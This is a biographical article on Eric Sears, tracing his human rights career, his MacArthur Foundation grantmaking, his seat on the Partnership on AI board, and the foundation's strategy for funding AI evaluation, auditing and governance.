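# Eric Sears: career and work at the MacArthur Foundation

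## Education and human rights work, to 2016

Eric Sears directs Technology in the Public Interest, a program of the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation that funds work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). In *Oversight to Advance a People Centered Future with AI*, Sears and Castleberry describe a strategy of funding better ways to test and audit AI systems and the laws that would make these checks effective. Before working on AI, Sears worked in human rights, first as an advocate and then as a funder.

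The MacArthur Foundation is one of the largest independent foundations in the United States. John D. MacArthur, the sole owner of a Chicago insurance company, left it assets of about $1 billion when he died in 1978. Those assets had grown to roughly $9.2 billion by the end of 2024, and the foundation paid out $561.6 million in grants and charitable investments in 2025, according to its *Foundation FAQs*. Because it takes no government money and does not solicit donations, its board and staff have a good deal of freedom in choosing what to support, though it does not fund attempts to influence action on specific legislation.

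A program officer manages the foundation's grants in one field. Most applications for project grants begin with an invitation from the staff, according to Chandra Palmer's *An Opportunity for Transparency* (2023), and the program officer keeps in touch with the applicant from then on. The applicant submits a description of the planned work, budgets, and financial statements. The program officer analyzes the proposal for the foundation's leadership, in some cases including the board, and the leadership decides whether to fund it. A recent MacArthur Foundation job notice, *Program Officer, Native Self-Determination*, also lists finding organizations worth funding, checking them before a grant, reading their reports afterward, and traveling once or twice a month. Both descriptions date from long after Sears started, and the routine in 2009 may have differed. The division of labor matters for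 interpreting his record, because a program officer has real influence over who gets to apply but does not make the final decision on a grant.

### Education

Sears holds a Bachelor of Arts from Saint Louis University, in Missouri, and a Master of Science from the London School of Economics. Both degrees are listed in three biographies titled *Eric Sears*, from the World Economic Forum, the MacArthur Foundation (a staff profile) and the Partnership on AI. The Partnership on AI, whose board Sears later joined, is a nonprofit that brings companies, civil society, academics and media together to write good practice for AI. The three biographies share whole phrases and probably draw on one text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent sources would be. None of them states what Sears studied or when he graduated.

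Sears's first degree was in peace and conflict studies and political science, and his master's was in human rights, according to an English biography reproduced on Zonebourse's page *Eric Sears*. The biography, which dates from when he was still a program officer, also gives May 2009 as the date he joined the MacArthur Foundation. Zonebourse, a French-language financial data site, is an odd source for this information, but it is the only one for his degree subjects.

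The site's table of posts is wrong or at least badly out of date. It shows no current position for Sears and lists the MacArthur Foundation as a former employer, although he wrote as one of its directors in the foundation's *What Our Directors Learned from the Field in 2025*. The biography above the table looks more reliable. It refers to "the Foundation", as an organization's own staff page would, and it agrees with the official biographies where they overlap. However, no original has been found, and the MacArthur Foundation's profile gives no joining date. The degree subjects and the month of May 2009 are therefore plausible but rest on one secondhand copy.

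### Amnesty International USA

Before joining the MacArthur Foundation, Sears worked for two human rights organizations, Human Rights First in New York and Amnesty International USA. The biography on Zonebourse places the Human Rights First job directly before his move to Chicago, which suggests that he worked at Amnesty earlier. No source gives start or end dates for either job.

Sears worked in the Washington office of Amnesty International USA, the American section of the worldwide human rights movement. He held several positions there, and the biographies single out his work running a campaign to reform US counterterrorism policy. According to his MacArthur Foundation profile, he "launched and managed" the campaign. A 2014 biography for Cyber Dialogue, a Canadian conference on internet policy, uses only "managed", and the claim that he started the campaign appears only in the later biographies.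 None of the biographies includes the campaign's name, budget or achievements.

Amnesty was then running an international campaign against torture and ill-treatment in the "war on terror," the Bush administration's term for its response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Amnesty International's *Military commissions for “war on terror” detainees* (2006) was part of that campaign. Military commissions were special tribunals that the US government set up to try foreign detainees outside the ordinary courts. Amnesty objected to the abuse itself, and also argued that some governments had begun to defend harsh interrogation and detention as justifiable and necessary, which endangered international law's absolute ban on torture. It is unclear whether the campaign Sears managed was the American arm of this one or a separate undertaking.

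Sears also helped to create a crisis program at Amnesty International USA. The 2014 conference biography gives its name as Crisis Response, and later biographies give it as Crisis Prevention and Response. The older text on Zonebourse doesn't name a program and includes only the statement that he played a key role in developing the organization's ability to respond to human rights emergencies. In every version, he is one of several people involved. The program continued after he left. Amnesty International USA's *Our Contributors*, a later list of writers for the organization's blog, includes a managing director of Crisis Prevention and Response and an emergency response manager who worked on armed conflicts and other urgent situations.

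### Human Rights First

At Human Rights First, an advocacy group, Sears was a program officer in the Crimes Against Humanity program. According to Zonebourse, he did research and advocacy within the United Nations system on ending atrocity crimes (genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity) and on strengthening the international courts and other bodies that deal with them. His first title at the MacArthur Foundation was also program officer, but his job at Human Rights First did not involve giving out grants.

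In 2008 the program worked mainly on the weapons reaching Darfur, the region of western Sudan where the government and allied militias had been fighting rebels and attacking civilians since 2003. The UN had imposed an arms embargo in 2004 and extended it in 2005. On October 9, 2008, Human Rights First (2008) released a study of which countries were supplying Sudan despite the embargo. The researchers compared entries in three public trade databases, two run by the UN and one by the European Union, with press reports. Twelve countries, including China, India, Iran, Kenya and Russia, had reported shipping arms directly to Sudan. Sudan listed imports of weapons made in twenty-four others, including the United States, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Some of these governments denied any sale. The researchers thought it likely that a third country had passed the weapons on, or that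 Sudan saw some political advantage in misreporting their origin.

Sudan reported buying $76.3 million in weapons since 2004, excluding fighter jets and combat aircraft, but the exporting countries reported selling it only $19.3 million. Human Rights First concluded that exporters were underreporting, and that even the larger figure was far too low for a country with a defense budget of more than $1.4 billion for 2004 to 2006. Governments reported all of these trade figures voluntarily. If Sudan had reasons to misstate its purchases, as the researchers allowed, the gap is weaker evidence that the exporters underreported. The finding about the twelve direct suppliers is firmer because it rests on their own admissions.

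On December 12, Julia Fromholz, the program's interim director, briefed the UN Security Council committee that oversees sanctions on Sudan. Human Rights First (2008) described such a briefing by a nongovernmental organization as rare. She asked the Council to put travel bans and asset freezes on people known to have broken the embargo, and to blacklist the aviation companies that carried the arms. She also wanted the embargo to cover all of Sudan, Chad and the northern Central African Republic, because a ban limited to Darfur was easy to get around. But the group's research had identified China and Russia as the largest suppliers, and either could veto a new resolution.

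Fromholz also disputed the Sudanese government's account of the war. President Omar al-Bashir had claimed on television in October that the situation in Darfur was now "very normal." According to a report that Common Dreams (2008) covered in early December, bombing and fighting displaced about 90,000 people in North Darfur between July and October.

The other half of the program's work concerned international justice, on which Sears's two former employers worked together. Human Rights First's *“Justice for Darfur” Campaign Launched* (2008) records that in April 2008 both organizations joined a coalition pressing for the arrest of two suspects wanted by the International Criminal Court, the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for atrocity crimes. The court issued a warrant for Bashir himself on March 4, 2009. In Human Rights First's *Rights Group Urges International Community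 to Back Charges Against Sudan’s President* (2009), Fromholz called on other governments to support the decision, arguing that Darfur could not have lasting peace without justice.

Sears's name is not on any of this work. Betsy Apple, who directed the program in October 2008, co-wrote the arms report, and Fromholz gave the briefing at the UN. Sears's job was research and UN advocacy, and if he did leave for the MacArthur Foundation in May 2009, he was probably on the staff for at least the last of these events. He was therefore likely involved in some way, but this is not enough to credit him with a particular document or meeting.

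### Human rights grants at the MacArthur Foundation

The move took Sears from a grant-funded organization to a grantmaker in a field he already knew. The foundation had funded human rights work since 1978, when it made its first grant in the area to Amnesty International. Its priorities in the spring of 2009 were close to those of the Crimes Against Humanity program. The MacArthur Foundation's *Advancing Human Rights and International Justice* (2009), a brochure from the month Sears is supposed to have arrived, opens with a statement by Jonathan Fanton, then the foundation's president, about ending impunity for the worst crimes against humanity. Since the 1990s, much of the foundation's human rights funding had gone toward building up the International Criminal Court, with further programs for local groups in Russia, Nigeria and Mexico.

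In 2010 the foundation reviewed its human rights grants and found four trends that called for a different approach. Media Rights Agenda's *MacArthur Announces New Human Rights and International Justice Grantmaking Strategy* lists them as growing threats to freedom of speech and association, new demands for accountable government, more attention to justice at the national and local level, and rapid advances in communications technology. Grants under the revised strategy aimed to defend freedom of expression and improve criminal justice, with a special focus on Mexico, Nigeria and Russia. The foundation treated technology as a means of pursuing both aims.

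Technology was becoming a specialty for Sears. By 2014 he was overseeing several areas of the human rights grantmaking, and the Cyber Dialogue biography mentions two of them, efforts to advance "an open and secure internet" and the use of technology to strengthen human rights protections. Grants for an open and secure internet go to groups that work on the internet's rules and engineering, because censorship or surveillance at that level affects everyone who speaks online. Grants in the second area pay for tools and training, such as video, that help people document abuses. Nothing in the record shows whether Sears contributed to the 2010 review or took on these areas after others had settled the strategy.

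The MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Awards Nearly $10 Million in Grants to Defend Free Expression* (2014), a press release of April 1, lists 22 human rights grants worth $9,475,000. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group in San Francisco, received $600,000 for its work on an open internet, free expression and privacy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in Washington, received $400,000 for a project that aimed to keep the internet's technical design favorable to free expression. This was a fairly specialized project for a human rights program to fund, and it rests on the view that engineers' choices about standards can protect or undermine a right as surely as a law can.

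Two smaller grants in the round, to the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore and the Global Network Initiative in Washington, also concerned internet policy or the conduct of technology companies. The four grants total $1.45 million, about 15 percent of the total for the round. Another $1.15 million went to three groups that used video or other technology for advocacy and political accountability. The two largest awards were for more traditional work. The National Security Archive, which gets government documents declassified and makes them usable as evidence of abuses, received $1.5 million, and Physicians for Human Rights received $1 million. Technology was a solid but minor part of the program. The press release quotes the foundation's president, Robert Gallucci, and its director of human rights, Mary Page, but does not mention Sears. The internet grants fell within the area he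 oversaw that year, but they were the program's grants, not his personal decisions.

Sears also represented the MacArthur Foundation on the operations committee of the Smart Chicago Collaborative, a civic group that worked to expand residents' access to technology, and oversaw all of the foundation's grants to it. The group's page about him is undated, but he did this as a human rights program officer, which places it in the same period. Digital access in Chicago has little obvious connection with mass atrocities or with courts in Mexico and Russia. One explanation is that the foundation had no separate technology program yet and Sears was the staff member who already handled such grants. By the time of his World Economic Forum biography, which lists him as a senior program officer, he had established a separate line of grantmaking on rights in the digital age.

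## Building the technology program and joining the Partnership on AI, 2017 to 2024

Sears joined the board of the Partnership on AI in January 2017, the earliest dated evidence of his work on artificial intelligence. Ravipati's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board*, a news report of January 30, lists him as a senior program officer. Over the next seven years MacArthur's grants on digital rights grew into a separate program, and Sears became its director.

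### The first board of the Partnership on AI

Large technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, formed the Partnership in September 2016, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). On January 27, 2017, it announced a board of twelve trustees, whose names MacDailyNews reprinted in *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017). Six trustees worked for those five companies and Apple, which had just joined. The six independent members were Sears, Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's top economic adviser.

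The Partnership distinguished loosely between the two sides. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, but Ravipati noted that it had support from Microsoft and from Amazon's cloud computing division, and both companies already had people on the board.

Sears announced his appointment on MacArthur's website the same day. In *Understanding the Public Interest Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he wrote that he would serve as a philanthropic representative "at the Partnership's invitation and MacArthur's request." The seat was therefore part of his job. He was the only member of the first board from a grantmaking foundation.

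The essay gives MacArthur's reasons for entering the field. AI systems were beginning to assist or replace people in making decisions, and Sears saw opportunities in this for solving complex problems. The dangers he listed included bias against historically disadvantaged groups, which can arise when software learns from unfair past decisions. Another was that people might not be able to understand AI systems or hold anyone accountable for them. If no one can explain why a system turned down a loan application, for example, the applicant has little basis for an appeal. Sears also wanted developers to protect civil rights, civil liberties, security and safety.

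Sears thought these problems were unlikely to get enough attention without philanthropic support for research, policy and practice. He did not explain in 2017 why companies and governments would fall short, and he wrote about the companies in a friendly tone. In a similar statement in an early Partnership on AI biography, he described the Partnership as a timely forum where industry, civil society and academia could examine the risks together and agree on ways to reduce them.

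The same biography lists him as a member of a World Economic Forum network on AI, the "internet of things" (everyday devices connected to the internet) and the future of trust. It gives no dates, and no other source mentions the membership.

Sears was the board's founding vice chair, with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as chair. Pairing a foundation officer with a company scientist fit the even division of the board's seats. It is unclear exactly when Sears became vice chair, because neither his essay nor the January 2017 announcement mentions the role. His World Economic Forum biography gives both titles, vice chair and senior program officer, so he was still a senior program officer while he held the role.

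Board members were volunteers who gave strategic guidance, and the Partnership's own staff carried out the work. None of the sources records how Sears voted or what he proposed. The clearest change to the board during his vice chairmanship came from new bylaws, described in the Partnership's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*, an undated announcement from when Horvitz was still chair. The board planned to grow to 18 members over three years. The bylaws guaranteed a balance between directors from for-profit companies and those from nonprofit, public and academic organizations, and they opened the company seats to businesses other than the founders. Horvitz and Rose, who chaired the nominations committee, commented on the changes, but Sears did not.

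### MacArthur's money and a member's resignation

MacArthur also funded the Partnership. MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists five grants: $1 million in 2017, $5,000 in 2019, $800,000 in 2020, $750,000 in 2022 and $750,000 in 2025. The $5,000 grant paid for an event on ethics at a major AI conference in Vancouver. The other four were general operating support, which the Partnership could spend on any of its work. MacArthur made the first four grants, totaling $2,555,000, in the years when Sears was on the board.

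This put Sears in two roles that can conflict. A board member should act in the organization's interest, while a funder's staff must judge whether that organization deserves more money. MacArthur's list does not show which employee handled each grant, so it is unknown whether Sears recommended any of them or stepped aside. The connection was, however, public from the first day, and MacArthur had asked him to take the seat. The foundation renewed its support in 2025, after he had left. By then the yearly amount had fallen by about half, from $500,000 under the 2017 grant to roughly $240,000, but most of that decline came while he was still a director.

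Board seats were split evenly, but companies provided much more of the Partnership's funding than philanthropy did. In 2024, the year Sears left, 80 percent of the funding was corporate and 14 percent came from philanthropy, according to Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

Access Now, an international digital rights group, had already resigned over the question of who had influence in the Partnership. It left on October 13, 2020, after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society's role was shrinking. It said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and could not reconcile the Partnership's work with that position.

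Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, responded in an interview with VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the organization had been running programs for only two years. As an early sign of progress, she pointed to Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio). On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where taking a position would do the most good.

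Lyons's evidence was thin. Joining a contest does not show that a company changed a product, and she declined to name the companies involved in some of her other examples. But the Partnership was capable of criticism, and had opposed the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessment, where software helps predict how a defendant will behave if released before trial. Facial recognition was harder because the members were on opposite sides. Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans. Because the Partnership worked by consensus, it could hardly have endorsed Access Now's position. The dispute was about the organization as a whole, and neither side mentioned Sears.

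By 2024, the Partnership had produced somewhat more. It had published 16 case studies on how companies, news organizations and civil society groups were applying its guidelines for AI-generated media, and it required supporters of the guidelines to contribute them. These organizations mostly reported on themselves, so the case studies are better evidence of participation than of good conduct.

### Leaving the board

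Partnership on AI (2023) announced on October 4, 2023, that Sears's term as vice chair was ending, along with Horvitz's term in office. Jerremy Holland of Apple became chair, and Jatin Aythora of the BBC and Joelle Pineau of Meta became vice chairs. Sears and Horvitz remained as full board directors.

Both men left the board in 2024. The Partnership on AI named six new directors in an announcement dated July 24 in its list of posts, and said the two founders' terms had ended. Sears had served for about seven and a half years. One of the new directors was Lori McGlinchey, who ran the Ford Foundation's technology program, so the board still included someone from a large American foundation.

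Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, thanked both founders for "visionary leadership," and Holland credited them with guiding the organization to its current influence. Departing founders usually receive this kind of praise, and neither Finlay nor Holland mentioned any specific decision or project of Sears's.

### A separate technology program

No source records when MacArthur put Sears in charge of a technology program. His role seems to have grown out of the internet grants he handled in the human rights program. According to his World Economic Forum biography, he "established and manages" the foundation's work on digital civil liberties and the social effects of machine intelligence. The Partnership on AI biography describes nearly the same portfolio but says only that he "leads" it. The claim that he established this work is plausible because he had worked on these subjects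 for years, but it comes from a single short biography.

In 2020, the program, by then called Technology in the Public Interest, set its first strategy for supporting the field. Sears and Castleberry later recalled that, according to the data available then, the people and organizations doing this work did not see themselves as part of one field. This helps explain why the strategy focused on building one.

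MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest*, in a version updated in June 2022, sets out the plan. Its goal was to advance equity and justice by strengthening what the foundation called an "ecosystem" of people and organizations working on the social impacts of technology. There were five approaches:

- supporting a wider range of organizations, including researchers, litigators, advocates and organizers
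- building connections between them
- paying for research on technology's social effects, and for spreading the results
- helping historically marginalized people to organize and gain influence over technology
- promoting laws, standards and enforcement that protect human and civil rights

The approaches were meant to reinforce one another. If a researcher finds that a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants from one group, the finding alone changes little, but a lawyer could use it in a lawsuit, an advocacy group could use it to argue for a new rule, and organizers could involve the applicants themselves. This only works if there are lawyers, advocates and organizers who have enough money and hear about the research.

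MacArthur mainly gave general operating support, by invitation, to organizations that contributed to at least two of the five approaches. Groups led by or serving marginalized people were central to its choices. Grants without a fixed project let an organization keep its staff and respond to events, which matters in a field where the technology changes quickly, but their results are harder to trace. The expected outcomes were also broad, such as stronger relationships and more widely available knowledge, and none had a numerical target. MacArthur did hire an outside firm, Social Policy Research Associates, to evaluate the program.

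Sears and Castleberry later concluded that the situation had "changed significantly" and that an "emerging, if fragile" ecosystem now existed, though they were assessing a program they ran. Public interest in AI also rose sharply in those years for reasons unrelated to MacArthur, and some of the growth would probably have happened without its grants.

The emphasis on marginalized groups extended beyond Sears's program. Probably in the first half of 2022, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, discussed with Matias how a foundation should use its influence over the groups it funds. Palfrey said that philanthropy needed to "put a thumb on the scale in favor of diversity." The foundation called this principle the Just Imperative and used it to guide its decisions generally. Palfrey also wanted to leave grantees free to do their work, which was one reason he gave for preferring general operating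 grants.

J. Nathan Matias, a Cornell University researcher, described the kind of independent study this field can produce. In 2016 his lab worked with the volunteers who ran a large science forum on Reddit to test ways of preventing harassment. They found measures that reduced harassment by eight percentage points and drew a broader range of people into the discussions. The lab built its own software and worked independently of Reddit, so the company had no control over the question or the findings.

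### The argument for "affirmative visions"

The 2022 strategy also called for "affirmative visions" of technology, meaning ideas of what technology should be like, not only what it should be prevented from doing. Sears argued for them in *Advancing Affirmative Visions of Technology Rooted in the Public Interest*.

Sears was much more critical of the industry than he had been in 2017. He wrote that technology companies were "driven by profit" and answered mainly to investors and shareholders, so the public could not depend on them to act in its interest. A few had also gained enormous wealth and power as people came to rely on their products. This criticism explains why outside funding was needed, which the earlier essay had not done. If companies have little incentive to do certain work, someone else has to pay for it, and Sears wanted his program to give priority to work that other institutions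 could not or would not support.

Most of the program's existing grantees studied the harms of technology or pressed for oversight. Sears considered this work essential but incomplete. His first example was biased decision-making software. Researchers had exposed the problem, and technical fixes and new rules were beginning to reduce it, but such rules mainly govern what people may do with a system. They do not produce a different system designed from the start to serve the public interest. His second example was social media. Regulators could reduce the harm that platforms caused, but this would not create a better platform.

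The distinction is useful, though less sharp than Sears made it, because regulation can change design. A law requiring lenders to give reasons for every automated refusal, for instance, would push developers toward systems that can supply them. Still, a company could comply with such a law and keep the same business model, and Sears was asking for alternatives to that model. The essay is weaker on practical details, since Sears did not describe what a publicly minded platform or AI system would look like, who would run it, or how it would compete with companies that have far more money than any foundation.

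Sears admitted that the program was in the early stages of exploring these ideas. He said it was learning from two MacArthur grantees he considered pioneers, the Distributed AI Research Institute and People's Tech Project. He also planned to work with other funders through the NetGain Partnership.

The essay is undated but most likely dates from late 2022 or early 2023. It belongs to the MacArthur Foundation's *Reflections on Community, Collaboration, and Justice*, a collection by the heads of the foundation's programs. Carruth's *Creativity is Participatory by Design*, in the same collection, discusses the 2022 class of MacArthur Fellows. The foundation's earlier collection, *Program Directors Reflect on Creative Leadership and Addressing Inequities*, published on December 16, 2021, includes a different essay by Sears, on philanthropy and the accountability of technology companies.

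Sears wrote that the program had launched a new strategy "last year," which does not match the 2020 date he and Castleberry gave later. If the essay appeared in early 2023, he may have meant the version updated in June 2022. Alternatively, the foundation may have settled the strategy in 2020 and only launched it publicly in 2021.

### From associate director to director

Sears became associate director sometime between January 2017 and 2022. The Partnership on AI biography calls him a senior program officer. Its page dates from after October 2020, because Lyons was still executive director then and the page lists Finlay as her acting successor. But the biography omits his vice chairmanship and may have been out of date, so it does little to narrow that range. Palfrey called him associate director in the conversation with Matias, and an undated older MacArthur Foundation profile gives the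 same title.

MacArthur's website makes it harder to tell when Sears held each title because it puts his current title next to essays he wrote years ago. The page for the "affirmative visions" essay has "Director" beside his name but "Associate Director" in the introduction. The introduction is better evidence of his title at the time, since it appears to preserve the original wording. The foundation also included him among its "Program Directors" in that collection, but that group label does not establish his rank.

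The Partnership still listed Sears as associate director in its announcement of October 4, 2023. The first essay that introduces him as director is his *Navigating the Rise of Advanced AI with Governance*, on AI regulation. It is also undated, but it mentions the December 2023 agreement on the European Union's AI Act and Google's renaming of Bard as Gemini, which suggests early 2024. The foundation introduced its directors' essays about 2023 in *Reflecting on Hope and Transition* on February 1, 2024, and this one was probably among them. Sears was therefore most likely promoted between October 2023 and early 2024. The promotion may have changed his duties very little, because Palfrey had already described him as the program's leader when he was associate director.

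## Director of Technology in the Public Interest: the present role

Sears was still the program's director in early 2026. The most recent evidence is an undated essay on MacArthur's own use of AI, which Mack and Sears signed with their titles. In it, they describe grants from February 2026 as recent. There is no later evidence that he has stayed in the post or left it. Several older biographies still online, such as the World Economic Forum's, give his earlier titles.

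### The new strategy

The program now has a five-year strategy to strengthen "democratic oversight and innovation in the governance of AI" through evaluation, auditing and other ways of holding people accountable for what AI systems do. Sears presented it with Leah Castleberry, a program officer, probably in late 2025 or early 2026, since they mention Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that launched in October 2025.

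Sears and Castleberry distinguish evaluations from audits. An evaluation assesses how a system performs, especially how safe it is. An audit checks the system against a standard or regulation to see whether the people responsible have complied. If a hospital uses software to flag possible cancers on scans, an evaluation could measure how many cancers the software misses, and in which patients. An audit would also need a rule to check against, such as a maximum error rate. Without an agreed rule, two auditors could disagree about whether the same software passed. Sears and Castleberry therefore think that effective governance depends on shared approaches to both evaluations and audits.

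Sears and Castleberry want AI companies to take part in this work but not to be in charge of it, given the companies' "incentives and behaviors to date." A developer that designs its own test can choose what to measure and which results to publish. But the company usually controls outside evaluators' access to the system, and Sears and Castleberry do not explain how evaluators would get it. A law could require companies to provide access, so the research they want to fund depends partly on success in policy.

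The MacArthur Foundation divides the program's grants into three kinds. Research grants go to organizations that develop and apply evaluation and audit methods. Policy grants support work on AI laws and regulations, including analysis, education and enforcement. The third kind supports networks of practitioners in fields where mistakes can do serious harm, such as healthcare and education. These grants reach people who have some power of their own because they buy and use AI. For example, a group of hospitals could refuse to buy diagnostic software that lacks independent test results, without waiting for a legislature to act.

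The program is also exploring two newer areas. One is AI's role in national security and geopolitics. Sears and Castleberry are skeptical that countries are in a "race" to build the most advanced AI. They see no end point to this race and think it mainly increases company profits. The other is linguistic diversity. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, so they tend to work worse in languages with little written material online, which an English-only evaluation would miss.

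The earlier strategy covered technology in general, and its main purpose was to build a field of organizations working on technology's social effects. The new strategy covers AI and gives those organizations a more specific task. This makes sense if the field is now established, though the narrower focus could leave some older grantees outside the new priorities.

Two earlier themes are now less prominent. Helping marginalized people organize was one of the original five approaches but is not among the current three, although Sears and Castleberry still want evaluation methods that "center communities." The other theme is positive alternatives to existing technology, which Sears had urged philanthropy to support in *Advancing Affirmative Visions of Technology Rooted in the Public Interest*. He and Castleberry still want such alternatives, but none of the three kinds of grant is specifically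 for building them. MacArthur now does more of that through other programs.

The program still chooses its grantees by invitation and prefers to give them general operating support, but unrestricted money suits the new strategy less well than the old one. Almost anything that kept a good organization running counted as progress when the aim was to build strong organizations, but the aim is now better auditing, and a grantee that also does other work may spend the money on that work instead.

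The results will also be hard to measure. MacArthur expects the program to show that it contributed to four outcomes: shared evaluation and audit practices, AI rules shaped by civil society, stronger networks of practitioners, and more research and journalism on AI's effects. As before, none has a numerical target. Contributing is also a fairly easy standard to meet, since a state might pass an auditing law for many reasons and several funders could reasonably take some credit. MacArthur plans to evaluate the program and publish findings as they become available.

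### Governing advanced AI

Sears had made the case for much of this in his early 2024 essay on governing advanced AI. He argued that the industry tended to release products first and deal with the damage later because it lacked incentives to behave differently, and he expected regulation to supply them. His main American example was President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, which covered civil rights, safety, national security, competition, privacy and the treatment of workers. Sears thought the order went "a long way" toward addressing the concerns that researchers and advocates had raised, but he also wanted new laws to prevent harm and give victims a remedy.

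Sears's argument for philanthropy started from the companies' heavy spending to influence the new rules. He accepted that they had a legitimate role in informing regulation and improving their own practices, but argued that they "cannot be relied upon to act alone." Civil society groups needed money to take part in the same debates, and he thought private foundations would have to provide it for the foreseeable future. He expected the next three to five years to be decisive. His program would fund research on generative AI, networks of advocates, and new work on geopolitics and global governance, so he was already planning work in one of the current exploratory areas.

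The essay's optimism about the US government has not held up. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. MacArthur is now warier of governments, and its current strategy page criticizes them as well as companies for pursuing "AI dominance", warning that this race is eroding efforts to keep AI accurate, safe and respectful of human rights. Sears's argument for funding civil society does not depend on his forecast, and may be stronger when the government does less. But the grants may achieve less if no one in power is willing to listen to advocates. The practitioner networks partly address this problem, because they can change how institutions use AI without new legislation.

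Sears was also skeptical of technology leaders who warn that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He treated their view as ideological, and pointed out that some of them were eagerly building the technology and hoped to profit from it. He and Castleberry later complained that company leaders swing between describing AI as a cure for the world's problems and as a threat to its future. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a warning can serve the speaker's interests and still be correct, and Sears did not examine the arguments for such risks. This matters for his program because testing a model for catastrophic risks is also a form of evaluation. The strategy's emphasis on "real-world harms" could cover such tests, but Sears and Castleberry do not say whether they would fund them.

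### Finding allies outside the field

In 2025 the program met with people from national security, human rights, cybersecurity, healthcare and finance, as well as leaders and scholars from several faith traditions. Sears said in a collection of directors' reflections (MacArthur Foundation, 2025) that the groups had more in common than he had expected. Recurring concerns included building secure, trustworthy AI systems and finding ways to give assurance that systems were safe. But the groups thought about these subjects differently, and their different vocabularies made cooperation harder.

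Sears concluded that people working on AI in the public interest should adapt their language, which could help them form "unlikely coalitions" without giving up their core values. This advice is useful for a program that wants auditors, regulators and hospital staff to agree on standards, but it has limits. A defense official may call an AI system "secure" if a foreign government cannot steal or sabotage it, while a human rights lawyer may use the word to mean that people are protected from surveillance by their own government. The two could endorse the same sentence and still oppose each other's policies. Better wording would not have settled the Partnership on AI's dispute over facial recognition, which was a disagreement of this kind.

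His human rights background is most visible in an interview about the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a small organization that analyzes evidence of abuses. Truth commissions and international criminal tribunals have used its work. Matthiessen (2025) asked Sears about the group in March 2025 for *Why top funders back this small human rights organization with a global reach*, an article in the grantmaking publication Inside Philanthropy. Sears had followed HRDAG's work for years and praised its long relationships with local partners. "They don't parachute into a situation and do a project and leave," he said.

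Sears also valued the group's patience in gathering evidence so that the facts are ready when "accountability is possible," which may be many years after the abuse. His program's interest in auditing reflects the same concern, since a person harmed by an automated decision will struggle to challenge it if nobody kept a record of how the system worked. The comparison is limited because an auditor can often examine a system while it is still in use and prevent further harm, whereas a tribunal usually begins work after the worst has happened.

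The interview also helps explain the preference for general operating support, because a group that depends on project grants may have to leave when a project's money runs out.

### MacArthur's own use of AI

Sears also wrote a 2026 essay with Kristen Mack, MacArthur's vice president for communications, fellows and partnerships, about how the foundation itself uses AI. MacArthur adopted its first policy on staff use of AI in 2023 and has updated it since. Employees can decide whether and when to use AI tools, within rules on security and disclosure. The disclosure standards also apply to vendors, grantees and partners.

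Under the firmest rule Mack and Sears describe, MacArthur will not let AI decide on grants, hiring, strategy or anything else important enough to need a person's judgment. One reason they gave was that AI can produce false and misleading information, but this reason will weaken as the tools become more accurate. A better reason, which fits Sears's other work, is that a rejected applicant should be able to find a person who is responsible for the decision.

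The rule still allows many uses of AI in the work around a grant. Staff have used it to find bottlenecks in the foundation's procedures, look for patterns in data, and search the archives for overlooked lessons. They have also built chatbots to challenge their arguments and strategies. One purpose of using AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's policy, is to reduce the burden of applications and reports on grantees. Helping with a decision can be hard to distinguish from making it. Mack and Sears rule out having AI write a strategy but approve of it as an "input" into developing one, and a chatbot may considerably shape the strategy of an employee who relies on its criticism.

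In a staff survey, most respondents said AI had saved them time, and many users found that it clarified their thinking. Some raised concerns about bias and AI's environmental effects. Mack and Sears gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how widespread these views were. The policy gives formal responsibilities to a steering committee, whose members the foundation's president appoints from various departments. It is unclear whether Sears is a member.

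### Humanity AI, Current AI and AI Opportunity

Technology in the Public Interest was once MacArthur's main program on AI, but the foundation now has several other commitments in the area. The largest is Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. MacArthur is one of its ten founding partners, which include the Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations.

Humanity AI has its own head, Beth Goldberg. Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026) announced her appointment as the first executive director on July 29. Goldberg had spent eight years leading research and development at Jigsaw, a Google incubator. Like Sears, she had worked in human rights earlier in her career, including on protecting rights in the internet's infrastructure. Someone who knows how these companies work could be useful to a coalition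 that wants to challenge Silicon Valley's vision of AI, though hiring from Google may seem odd.

Humanity AI planned a first open call for proposals, with $10 million in funding, for work in the United States on education, labor and the economy, and the humanities and culture. The call did not include the coalition's two other focus areas, democracy and security. Those two are the closest to Sears's program, so the call overlapped little with what he funds.

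Current AI is an international partnership that funds AI intended to serve the public. The MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* describes how the foundation joined governments, technology companies and other philanthropies to launch it with an initial $400 million. The partners hope to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Part of the money will go toward improving access to useful local data in areas such as healthcare and media, which could also support linguistic diversity, one of Sears's interests. Grants from Technology in the Public Interest contribute to MacArthur's commitments to both Current AI and Humanity AI, but no source shows that Sears holds a formal position in either.

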